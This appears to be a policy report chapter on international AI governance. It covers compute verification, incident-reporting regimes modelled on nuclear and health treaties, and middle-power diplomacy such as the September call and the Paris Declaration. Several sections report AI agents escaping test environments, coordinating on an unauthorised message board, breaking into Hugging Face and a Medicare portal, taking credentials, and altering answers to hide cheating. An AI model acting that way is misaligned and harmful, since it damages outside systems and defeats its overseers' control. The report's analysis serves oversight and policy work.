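Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that even for computing power, the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that companies report themselves rather than independent measurements. Ansari rated 20 technical ways of monitoring AI hardware and found that the ones a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips, are the least developed. Chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the companies started now, enough chips would be in use between 2032 and the end of 2034.

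Smaller sites are much harder to detect. Researchers measure a site's capacity in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly detect a site with a capacity of 10,000 H100s or more if nobody is trying to hide it, mainly from satellite pictures of its cooling equipment. A site with a capacity of 1,000 looks much like an ordinary commercial building. If a state conceals its sites, even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice.

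Inspectors could enforce a high limit on the computing used to train AI much more easily than a low one. Four proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's review would ban training above a fixed limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. At that rate, a site with 1,000 chips could exceed the lowest limit in about a month, while a site with 10,000 would need about eight years to exceed the highest. But better training methods keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous model requires, which puts pressure on governments to lower the limit.

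Governments care about how dangerous an AI system is, but nobody has an instrument to measure that. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with the missiles covered by an American-Soviet treaty, which inspectors told apart by the neutrons they emitted. Experts on both sides could check these readings against an objective standard. No comparable method can detect an AI system's harmful behaviour before it happens, and research on how models work internally has not produced evidence that all experts would accept.

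Frontier AI resembles nuclear technology in its supply chain and biology in almost everything else. Inspectors could count a laboratory's chips, but they could not tell from its electricity use what it intends to do with them. The nuclear comparison will hold up fairly well if dangerous models continue to need enormous data centres. But if they come to need only a few hundred chips, an AI inspectorate will face roughly the problem that defeated the proposed verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention.

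### Access without giving away the secrets

Governments could start verifying agreements without waiting for new chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspectors with physical access to data centres can often make up for missing technology. Baker and colleagues also suggest interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers, both of which need little preparation. Staff are a useful source of information because a large training run involves many people, but a government determined to cheat could choose loyal staff and intimidate the rest.

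Timing would be a greater problem than in nuclear inspection. A frontier training run takes months, so inspectors who came once a year could easily arrive after the model was finished. They would need equipment that stayed on site, like the IAEA's cameras. Baker and colleagues discuss sensors that track a data centre's power use and devices that examine the traffic between chips, but nobody has properly tested these against a state trying to evade detection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes AI verification as a recently emerged field.

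Enforcing export controls would give inspectors practice in verification. They can estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to respond to a signal from a trusted server nearby. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that methods like this could help the United States enforce its chip rules now and support a wider agreement later. China might not welcome a system first used to enforce sanctions against it.

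Inspectors would also see valuable secrets. The IAEA must protect any commercial secrets it learns, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites that duty as a precedent for AI. The OPCW goes further by letting the host of a challenge inspection cover sensitive equipment and log off computers. This works well enough in a chemical plant, but in an AI laboratory it would restrict access to the computers that inspectors had come to examine.

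Even a list of sites can be sensitive. Iran has complained about a US reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and insists that the IAEA keep what it learns confidential. Hatz notes that some strategists want rival powers to deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening each other's AI infrastructure. A government that took such threats seriously would hesitate to tell an international agency where its data centres were. It would lose less by declaring the largest ones, which satellites can find anyway.

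None of the existing bodies is an obvious place to keep such information. The IAEA protects confidential information most strictly, but its staff are nuclear specialists and its mandate does not cover AI. The network of testing institutes has the right expertise but no legal powers, and China does not belong to it. A new agency could choose and vet its own staff, but it would begin with no record of keeping secrets.

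The international body should probably receive as few secrets as possible. As in Trager and colleagues' design, national authorities would examine the models, while international inspectors would check the computing records and confirm that the tests took place. Baker and colleagues suggest analysing sensitive data on small computer clusters that both sides have secured, so that only the result needs to leave the site. This would require much less trust than handing over a model, though the inspectors would still rely on the national authorities' honesty.

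### Who would act on the findings

Koopmanschap and Barten leave open who would run an inspection system and what would happen after a violation. The experience of the nuclear and chemical bodies suggests separating the decision that a state has broken the rules from the decision about punishment, as in aviation. A board that decides by majority could declare a violation even if the state concerned could veto sanctions in the Security Council. The board would leave the response to other governments.

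Such a board would need a rule for refusals, since a state with something to hide will usually refuse access before anyone can prove a violation. The simplest rule would be to count an unexplained refusal as a violation. Inspectors would then need to show only that the state had promised access and refused it, without proving what was in the building.

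## Incident reporting and emergency meetings

Inspectors check whether states and companies keep their promises, but an accident can happen even when nobody has broken one. Other governments then depend on five steps: someone detects the accident, those it may affect are notified, experts assess how serious it is, an authorized official issues an alert, and governments act together. A delay at any step holds up the ones after it. Governments have set up such procedures for nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks. In both fields, secrecy had made a disaster worse before they agreed on the present rules.

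### The nuclear conventions of 1986

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not warn other countries. Two days later, radioactive dust on a worker's shoes set off an alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant about 1,100 kilometres away. Swedish experts used wind data to trace the dust to the Soviet Union, and Moscow admitted the accident that evening.

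When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the IAEA had recently published voluntary guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents and providing assistance afterward. Government experts drafted two treaties in about four weeks that summer, and the agency's members adopted both on 26 September. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident came into force on 27 October 1986, and the convention on assistance followed on 26 February 1987.

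Under the notification convention, a state must report an accident "forthwith" if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could affect another country's safety. It informs the IAEA and, directly or through the agency, the countries at risk. The report gives the time, place and nature of the accident. The state then adds what it learns about the cause, the weather, radiation readings and the steps it is taking to protect people. Accidents with nuclear weapons are exempt, though states may report them voluntarily.

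The assistance convention lets a country ask other members or the IAEA for experts, equipment or medical treatment. They must answer promptly but may refuse, and the requesting country stays in charge of the assistance on its own territory.

These reporting duties took five months to arrange, whereas compulsory inspections took about 16 years. A state that reports an accident suffers some embarrassment, but it doesn't have to let foreign inspectors into its plants. The IAEA also already had members, staff and a text to start from. The conventions are therefore good evidence for extending existing bodies when the task is to pass on warnings.

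Neither convention contains penalties, and detecting a release does not force any country to explain it. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal, in the air. Researchers traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear plant, but Russia denied responsibility and no country has reported an accident.

### From SARS to the Pandemic Agreement

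The World Health Organization (WHO) runs the equivalent system for disease, the International Health Regulations. Until 2005 countries had to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. China therefore did not have to report SARS, a severe pneumonia that broke out in the southern province of Guangdong in November 2002 and eventually killed 774 people. It reported the outbreak to the WHO in February 2003, after rumours had spread abroad.

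WHO members adopted much broader regulations in May 2005, which came into force in June 2007. A government has 48 hours to assess a worrying event, using four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

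If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. Every country must also keep an office that the WHO can reach at any time. The WHO can act on news reports and other unofficial sources, and a country it asks about a rumour has 24 hours to reply. The WHO's director-general, advised by a committee of experts, can then declare an international emergency even if the affected country objects. The recommendations that follow are not binding.

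The system still lost time at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019 the WHO's staff found a statement about unexplained pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health authority. They asked China for information the next day and received a reply on 3 January. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by early January, but China did not share the sequence with the WHO until about 12 January. The expert committee was split when it met on 22 and 23 January, and the director-general declared an emergency on 30 January. An independent panel later found that the declaration could have come at least a week earlier. It also called February 2020 a lost month, because many governments waited to see what would happen even after the declaration.

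In June 2024 WHO members amended the regulations, adding a higher level of alarm called a "pandemic emergency", a committee to help countries carry out the rules, and a way to coordinate funding. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, and they came into force for most other countries that September.

WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but it is not in force. It still needs an annex on sharing samples of dangerous microbes, and then 60 ratifications. Under the planned annex, participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to 20% of the vaccines, medicines and tests they produce in a pandemic.

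### Why governments keep quiet

A government that reports an incident promptly often suffers economic losses as a result. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, other countries blocked its food exports, which cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. In November 2021, South Africa told the world about the Omicron variant of Covid-19. The warning benefited everyone, but within days dozens of countries had banned flights from southern Africa.

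Sometimes the national government doesn't know either, because local officials are afraid to pass on bad news. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the new disease.

Governments have less reason to hide an incident if they expect the news to leak, and the WHO has said that more than 60% of its first reports of outbreaks come from unofficial sources. Rewards for sharing information can also help. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 because it expected companies to use them for vaccines it could not afford. The Pandemic Agreement's 20% vaccine set-aside is meant to prevent a repeat.

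Aviation protects people who report safety mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes to NASA instead of the regulator that licenses them. NASA removes their names, and the regulator generally does not fine or suspend a pilot for an accidental violation reported within ten days. An AI engineer who sees an agent break out of a test has similar worries about blame and works for a company that has a lot to lose.

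### The attack on Hugging Face

The AI incidents of 2026 tested a reporting chain that hardly existed. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well some of its most advanced models could hack. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, according to Australia's electronic intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). Agents running on these models escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, whose investigators counted about 17,600 actions over five days, as Stanciuc reports. The agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

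Hugging Face announced the attack in mid-July. It could tell that an autonomous AI system had carried it out but did not say whose. OpenAI identified the agents as its own the following week, on 21 July, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *OpenAI autonomous AI agent escaped security test and hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

It is dangerous for a government not to know who is attacking it. If agents like these had entered a defence ministry's network, officials might have spent that week suspecting a rival state. Requiring the developer to tell the victim immediately would have shortened the period of doubt, but only once the developer had noticed the intrusion.

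A reporting rule would also need to define an incident without guessing at the AI's motives. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward says the agent had not "gone rogue" but had cheated at the task it was given. If a rule covered only malicious or rebellious AI, a company could argue that an attack like this one did not count. Unauthorised access to someone else's computer is much easier to establish than a motive.

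### The Medicare breach

On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate published advice about the Hugging Face attack. Nobody in the federal government knew then that another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website five weeks earlier.

OpenAI asked an internal model that lacked the safeguards of its public products how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. When the model could not find the figure, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that the models also accessed the websites of two other health bodies and a crime statistics bureau. OpenAI said the models took no records about individual patients or crimes.

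Emails and text messages that the government presented to parliament show how slowly the news travelled. The table draws mainly on Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
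| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber and AI safety officials have been told | 92 |
| 23 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 96 |
| 24 September | OpenAI tells the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which its agent had tried first | 97 |

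OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack led it to review billions of old training and test runs. It then took 29 days to write to an address where the public reports security flaws. Albanese called the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have handled its response better.

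The message was also incomplete. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but Stanciuc later reported that the agent had taken login credentials as well as internal files. The date of the breach was unclear too. ABC News reported that Albanese said it happened on 18 July, a month after the date in the tabled documents.

Part of the delay was Australia's own fault. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led with other agencies, found OpenAI's first notice inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures suited malicious hacking rather than an incident of this kind. Officials were unsure how novel the breach was, so they did not consider its wider implications early.

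### What a duty to notify would have changed

If OpenAI found the breach on 12 August, a rule requiring it to notify Australia within 72 hours would have brought the warning by 15 August, at least 26 days earlier than it came. A staffed contact point like the ones the health regulations require would have saved most of the 36 hours that the email sat unread, and might have saved several of the nine days the news took to reach the prime minister's office.

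That rule would not have helped during the first 54 days, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. Developers would also have to be required to monitor running agents, and to search old records once an agent has escaped. Stanciuc notes that OpenAI's agents had been involved in another incident in May, at RubyGems, a site that distributes software. If OpenAI had found and reported that incident promptly, Australia could have had a month's warning that such agents might attack outside systems.

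The threshold for reporting matters as much as the deadline. The breach did little direct harm, since the data was, in the deputy prime minister's words, "not particularly sensitive". A rule that required deaths or heavy losses would have excluded it, along with other near misses that warn governments before serious harm occurs. The health regulations would probably cover an equivalent event because it would be unusual and could easily happen elsewhere, so the answer to two of the four questions would be yes.

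The threat of punishment could discourage companies from reporting incidents. Albanese said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, and the review's recommendations include options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Australia has good reason to want consequences, but OpenAI found this breach by searching its own records, and another developer might decide that it is safer not to look. The law could avoid this by punishing concealment much more heavily than an accident that a company reports promptly.

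### Reporting rules for AI

Several governments have begun to write such rules. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November. The recommendation on reporting only asks the government to "consider" making it mandatory and time-bound. Legislation is due in 2027, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for "significant penalties".

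| Arrangement | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Would it have covered the Medicare breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most powerful models, to the EU's AI Office | Under the voluntary code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | Probably not, because the harm was small |
| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | Large developers, to the state's emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Probably not, because most categories require death or injury |
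| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Large developers, to the state | 72 hours | Doubtful, for similar reasons |
| Australia's planned law | Developers, to the government | Not yet decided | Yes, if it follows the review |
| OpenAI's disclosure framework, announced in September 2026 | OpenAI, to whomever it chooses | Set by the company | Yes, but nobody can enforce it |
| US–China incident channel | Two governments, to each other | None announced | No, because Australia is not part of it |

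Even if California's law had covered the breach, OpenAI would have reported it to a California office that has no duty to tell the Australian government. In the nuclear system, a plant tells its own regulator, and the regulator's government tells other countries. Some arrangements exist for AI companies to report incidents to their own regulators, but almost none exist for governments to tell other countries.

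A short treaty could commit states to pass on any report of an AI system that had entered, or might enter, computers in another country. Since 2024 the UN has kept a directory of national contacts for serious cyber incidents, which more than 100 states have joined, and in 2025 the OECD published a common format for describing AI incidents. Governments could use both without creating a new body. They would still have to agree that an AI agent breaking into a foreign website by accident counts as a reportable incident, and the directory's contacts would need to pass such reports to people who understand AI.

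OpenAI is also paying for a taskforce of outside Australian experts, which is due to propose better reporting rules before the end of 2026. OpenAI reported late, so it should not be the one to set reporting deadlines, though the taskforce's members may have good ideas.

### The Security Council briefing of 23 September

Albanese disclosed the Medicare breach on the day the UN Security Council met to discuss frontier AI. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, called the meeting, and its foreign minister chaired it. The Council deals with threats to international peace, so France had to explain why AI belonged there. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI makes it easier to obtain expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

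This was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems. It had discussed AI before, including in a debate a year earlier under South Korea's presidency, which is recorded in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

Bengio, who spoke first, told ambassadors that AI agents had broken out of their test environments, worked together to attack other systems and altered their answers to hide their cheating. According to Stanciuc, he said a person who did the same would be a criminal. He warned of catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. Companies admitted that their products posed catastrophic risks, he said, but had no convincing technical solution. He rejected their argument that competition forces them to keep going, saying the race results from their own choices. He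 wanted licensing, a shared system for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

Altman said that companies should not build a system unless they have strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. His company's agents had escaped two months earlier, so this is a demanding standard for it to meet. He also asked for rapid reporting of incidents, a system to classify them, and common ways to measure capabilities and assess risks.

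According to Xinhua, Amodei proposed that states start with narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed that they build systems for evaluating frontier models and verifying commitments. His third proposal was that they agree on common tests for misuse and loss of control, together with a notification system for AI incidents "significant to global security". The Medicare breach might well have fallen below that threshold.

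Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, spoke for the victim and suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Traces would have helped Australian officials, who were not confident that they understood the breach until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. But others could use a trace of a successful attack to repeat it, so companies should probably give it to the victim and trusted defenders before anyone publishes it. Delangue also criticised science-fiction imagery and warned against making decisions out of fear.

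The briefers agreed on incident reporting more than on anything else, but the members disagreed about what should follow. The United States warned against a drift towards global governance, and China took the opposite position.

### What the Council can do in an emergency

The UN Security Council can investigate a dangerous situation, recommend a response, impose sanctions and authorise force. It can also make rules for every state, as it did in 2004 when it required them all to outlaw the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution could require governments to report serious AI incidents, without waiting for 60 countries to ratify a treaty. It would need nine of the Council's 15 votes, with none of the five permanent members voting against it.

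The UN Security Council can hold a meeting more easily than it can order action. Any member can ask for a meeting, and if another objects, nine votes are enough to hold it and no veto applies. Countries outside the Council, such as Australia, can also bring a situation to its attention. With nine votes, France could therefore put an accident at an American laboratory on the agenda over American objections, but the United States could veto an order for the laboratory to stop.

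The Council's record in health emergencies is mixed. In September 2014 it unanimously declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and urged countries to send help and lift travel bans. During Covid-19 it did not adopt a resolution until 1 July 2020, partly because the United States and China could not agree on whether to mention the WHO. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, observes that the UN designed many of its procedures in the age of telegrams. Those procedures may be too slow for an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted five days.

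In the first hours of an AI incident, engineers need to shut down the agents, change stolen passwords and warn the next likely targets, and they cannot wait for ambassadors to meet. The International Health Regulations offer a better model for the alert itself, since they let one official declare an emergency on expert advice without a vote. No organisation has given anyone that power for AI.

The governments behind the September call want a meeting when a model crosses a capability threshold. A named official could also call that meeting within a fixed number of days of receiving a report. The official would still depend on the developer to report the crossing and on the developer's government to pass the report on.

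## How middle powers build norms

No government has a duty to tell others when a model developed on its territory crosses a dangerous threshold. Most governments asking for such a duty host no frontier developer, so they can't impose it alone. They can try to create a *norm*, a shared expectation, legally binding or not, about how states or companies should behave. Countries of similar size have done this for nuclear weapons and landmines.

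### Who counts as a middle power

A *middle power* is a state with significant diplomatic or economic weight that is neither the United States nor China. In *The Middle Power Moment*, Patrick (2026) traces the idea to Giovanni Botero, a sixteenth-century Italian diplomat, who thought such a state was strong enough to stand on its own. By that test, hardly any state is a middle power in AI. Australian and Canadian diplomats revived the term after the Second World War to claim a larger role for their countries at the UN.

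Patrick finds no agreed definition of a middle power, no threshold for being one and no agreed list of them. Most of the G20 apart from the two superpowers might qualify, but several would object. India sees itself as a future great power, Brazil prefers to be called a "major" or "emerging" one, and Britain, France and Russia have permanent seats on the Security Council. Patrick also argues that a middle power's influence depends on other states believing that it acts independently and cares about more than its own gain, and few now believe this of Russia.

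Writers on AI often use "middle power" more narrowly. Leicht's *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* uses it to mean most advanced economies other than the United States and China. That definition includes Denmark but not Kenya, though both signed the September call for control of frontier AI. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) includes Brazil, Mexico, India and South Africa.

The narrow use of "middle powers" is open to the criticism that the term is a polite name for America's richer allies. Some supporters of the idea nearly agree. *The Global South* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026), for example, recommends middle-power activism as the surest way to preserve the "Global West".

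### How a norm spreads

The best-known account comes from the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). They looked at how ideas such as votes for women went from eccentric to normal. Applied to diplomacy, their account has roughly five steps:

1. Sponsors frame a problem so that people come to see something familiar as unacceptable. Henry Dunant, a founder of the Red Cross, persuaded governments to treat wounded soldiers and the medics caring for them as neutral.
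2. The sponsors choose a forum where other states will listen and opponents can't easily stop them.
3. They persuade a first group of states to commit. These are often states that already agree or have little to give up.
4. Support reaches a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink think this rarely happens before about a third of the world's states have joined, which today would mean 65 countries.
5. Staying out becomes costly. The remaining governments join because they want approval or don't want to be the exception, and sometimes because they would lose trade or aid.

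Finnemore and Sikkink stress that a norm needs the support of "critical states", those without which it cannot achieve its purpose, as well as enough supporters overall. For example, if only countries without landmines had agreed to ban them, the ban would not have made any field safer.

The one-third figure is a rule of thumb drawn from a handful of norms that spread. Many others presumably gained a first group of supporters but never spread further.

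### The Irish resolutions

In 1958 three countries had nuclear weapons and several others were considering them. Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, could not stop any of them, but Ireland had a seat in the UN General Assembly, where every state has one vote and none has a veto.

While other proposals asked the nuclear powers to disarm, Aiken treated the spread of weapons to more countries as a separate danger. That spread threatened the nuclear powers as much as anyone else, which gave them a reason to listen. Aiken withdrew his first draft after a committee vote in which 37 states supported its main point and 44 abstained.

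The Assembly adopted a version in 1959 by 68 votes to none, with 12 abstentions. It adopted another in 1960, but this time the United States abstained because it wanted to keep the option of sharing nuclear weapons with its NATO allies. In December 1961 Aiken offered a text that both superpowers could accept, and the Assembly passed it unanimously.

The one-third rule fits this case badly. More than 80% of UN members voted for the Irish resolution in 1959, but the treaty took another nine years. It followed China's 1964 bomb test and the superpowers' growing worry about who would be next. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the treaty. Ireland had supplied the idea and kept it on the agenda, but the two superpowers decided when it would become law and kept their own weapons.

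The Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably changed what states do. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. American and Soviet protection of allies and the cost of building a bomb explain part of the difference. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the treaty in 1991.

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Staying out did limit access to nuclear trade for a while. After India's first test in 1974, exporting countries formed a group to restrict that trade. In 2008, at American urging, the group made an exception for India, which got much of what treaty members receive without giving up its bombs.

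### The mine-ban treaty

Ireland worked through an existing forum. The sponsors of the mine ban tried one, gave up on it and made their own.

Governments first negotiated over landmines under the same UN weapons convention they now use to discuss autonomous weapons. The convention works by consensus, so any member could block a ban, and a review conference in May 1996 ended with tighter limits instead. By then, campaigners had changed how people saw landmines. Six charities had launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992 and talked less about whether armies needed mines than about the farmers and children who stepped on them years after a war.

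In October 1996 Canada hosted a meeting in Ottawa for governments sympathetic to a ban on anti-personnel landmines. Fifty took part as supporters and 24 as observers. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them back to sign a treaty by December 1997. Austria wrote the first draft. At the final talks in Oslo, the rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a delay, but the other states refused, and it did not sign. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

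This case fits Finnemore and Sikkink's account much better, which is unsurprising because it was one of the cases they used to develop it. They count about 60 states supporting the ban by May 1997, roughly a third of all states, and think it helped that Britain and France, which had both made mines, came to support it that summer.

Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The norm also affected some non-members. The United States has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991, though in November 2024 it agreed to send some to Ukraine. But Russia, also a non-member, has laid enormous numbers there since 2022. Researchers recorded about 9,200 deaths and injuries from mines and other explosive remnants in 1999, about 3,500 in 2013 and more than 6,200 in 2024.

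Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew from the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the threat from Russia. Ukraine said in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which its terms do not allow. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in.

Three of the five countries that left signed the September call on AI, and Finland helped to write it. Leaving doesn't show that they signed insincerely, but it suggests they might drop a burdensome commitment once a neighbour that never made it becomes dangerous. A government that limited its own AI while a rival did not would also be tempted to drop its limits.

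A later treaty shows how little the support of many states can achieve without the countries that have the weapons. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and others sponsored a complete ban on nuclear weapons, and 122 states voted for it in 2017. More than 70 have joined, over a third of the world's states, but no nuclear-armed country has, and none has given up a bomb because of the treaty. Landmines were useful to armies but seldom essential, whereas governments with nuclear weapons think their survival may depend on them. The United States and China increasingly talk about frontier AI as though their survival may depend on it too.

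### The September call

On 16 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared AI companies to arms manufacturers. He told the news agency NTB that governments would step in if the heads of three arms companies said they were losing control of their products, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). The week before, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had publicly warned about the pace of AI development. The comparison is effective because the warnings come from the manufacturers. But governments license arms makers and are usually their main customers, which gives them ways to intervene that most governments lack with AI.

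Five days later Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". According to the text from the President of the Republic of Finland, the signatories ask for three things:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
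- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The first request has a gap in it. It asks companies for mandatory testing, but only a government can make a test mandatory.

The first signatories were leaders and ministers from Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland, Spain, Moldova, Turkey, Kazakhstan, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Singapore, Australia, Canada, Kenya and South Africa, along with the president of the European Commission. They left the statement open to others, and Stanciuc counted 21 countries a day later. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

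The sponsors want to use existing bodies for most of this work and are open to a new one for the rest. Stubb's own request is a little more definite than the shared text. In *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), he asks UN members to act so that the world has international bodies able to do the three tasks in the last request. Because "bodies" is plural, one organisation could set standards and another could verify them.

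Axworthy gave governments 14 months and a place to sign the mine ban, whereas the September call contains no deadline and no date for another meeting. A mine ban also defines exactly what a government may not do, so violations are much easier to identify than violations of the call's central principle, that AI must stay "under human direction, oversight and control".

Narrower norms would be easier to test. Global Partners Digital's *The AI Governance Void* (2026) lists some discussed on the sidelines of the India summit in February: red lines for certain capabilities and uses, guidelines on what companies disclose, and standard incident reports. It suggests pursuing them over two years in existing forums, such as the OECD, the G7 and the UN's Global Dialogue.

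Norway plans to make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

### The Paris Declaration

France, which had not signed the September call, involved the AI companies. On 9 November President Macron hosted about 50 people, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the Élysée Palace and by video. The Élysée published the result as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), but other governments call it the Paris Declaration.

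The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. An early report, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), put the count at six countries and ten companies, including Sakana AI of Japan.

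Neither the United States nor China signed, though the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks. No Chinese developer signed, and neither did Google or Meta. Only five of the 20 countries behind the September call are on the Dutch list, and Germany, Australia and Singapore are among the 15 that are not.

The signatories made three commitments, which are more detailed than anything in the September call.

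Governments, researchers and developers will work on a common framework of standards and methods for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with attention to cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. They agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. They expect the network of testing institutes to help.

**Responsibility for harm.** Governments recognised a need for laws that clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to be able to shut down models they control.

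The signatories will share information about serious incidents and early signs of danger, and will try to classify incidents in the same way. Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The shutdown commitment is the most useful because it covers training and internal use. Most government rules so far take effect only when a model goes on sale, so they would not have applied to OpenAI's agents in July. An outsider could also check whether a company is keeping the commitment by asking it to demonstrate a shutdown.

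The commitment on evaluators is much weaker. The September call was for mandatory testing and sufficient access. In Paris, the developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company that gives evaluators little access could continue to do so. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration is too weak, and that the signatories set no shared limits on risk.

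The sponsors of the mine ban refused to weaken their text for the United States, and it did not sign. France accepted weaker terms and the United States still did not sign, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did. Their signatures may turn out to be worth the weaker terms. Neither Aiken nor Axworthy asked arms makers to sign anything, because governments decided whether to use the weapons. In frontier AI, companies make many of the important decisions, so in some respects they are the critical states. But their signatures will mean little until someone checks whether they have kept their promises.

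The Paris signatories rely almost entirely on existing institutions. National authorities would oversee developers, and warnings would go through current cybersecurity arrangements. The signatories raise only one possible addition, agreeing to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for incidents would help.

### Bridgetown and the countries in between

Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, is too small to be considered a middle power, but it has sponsored international proposals before. In 2022 its prime minister, Mia Mottley, started a campaign to change how development banks lend to countries exposed to climate change, and larger governments took up parts of it.

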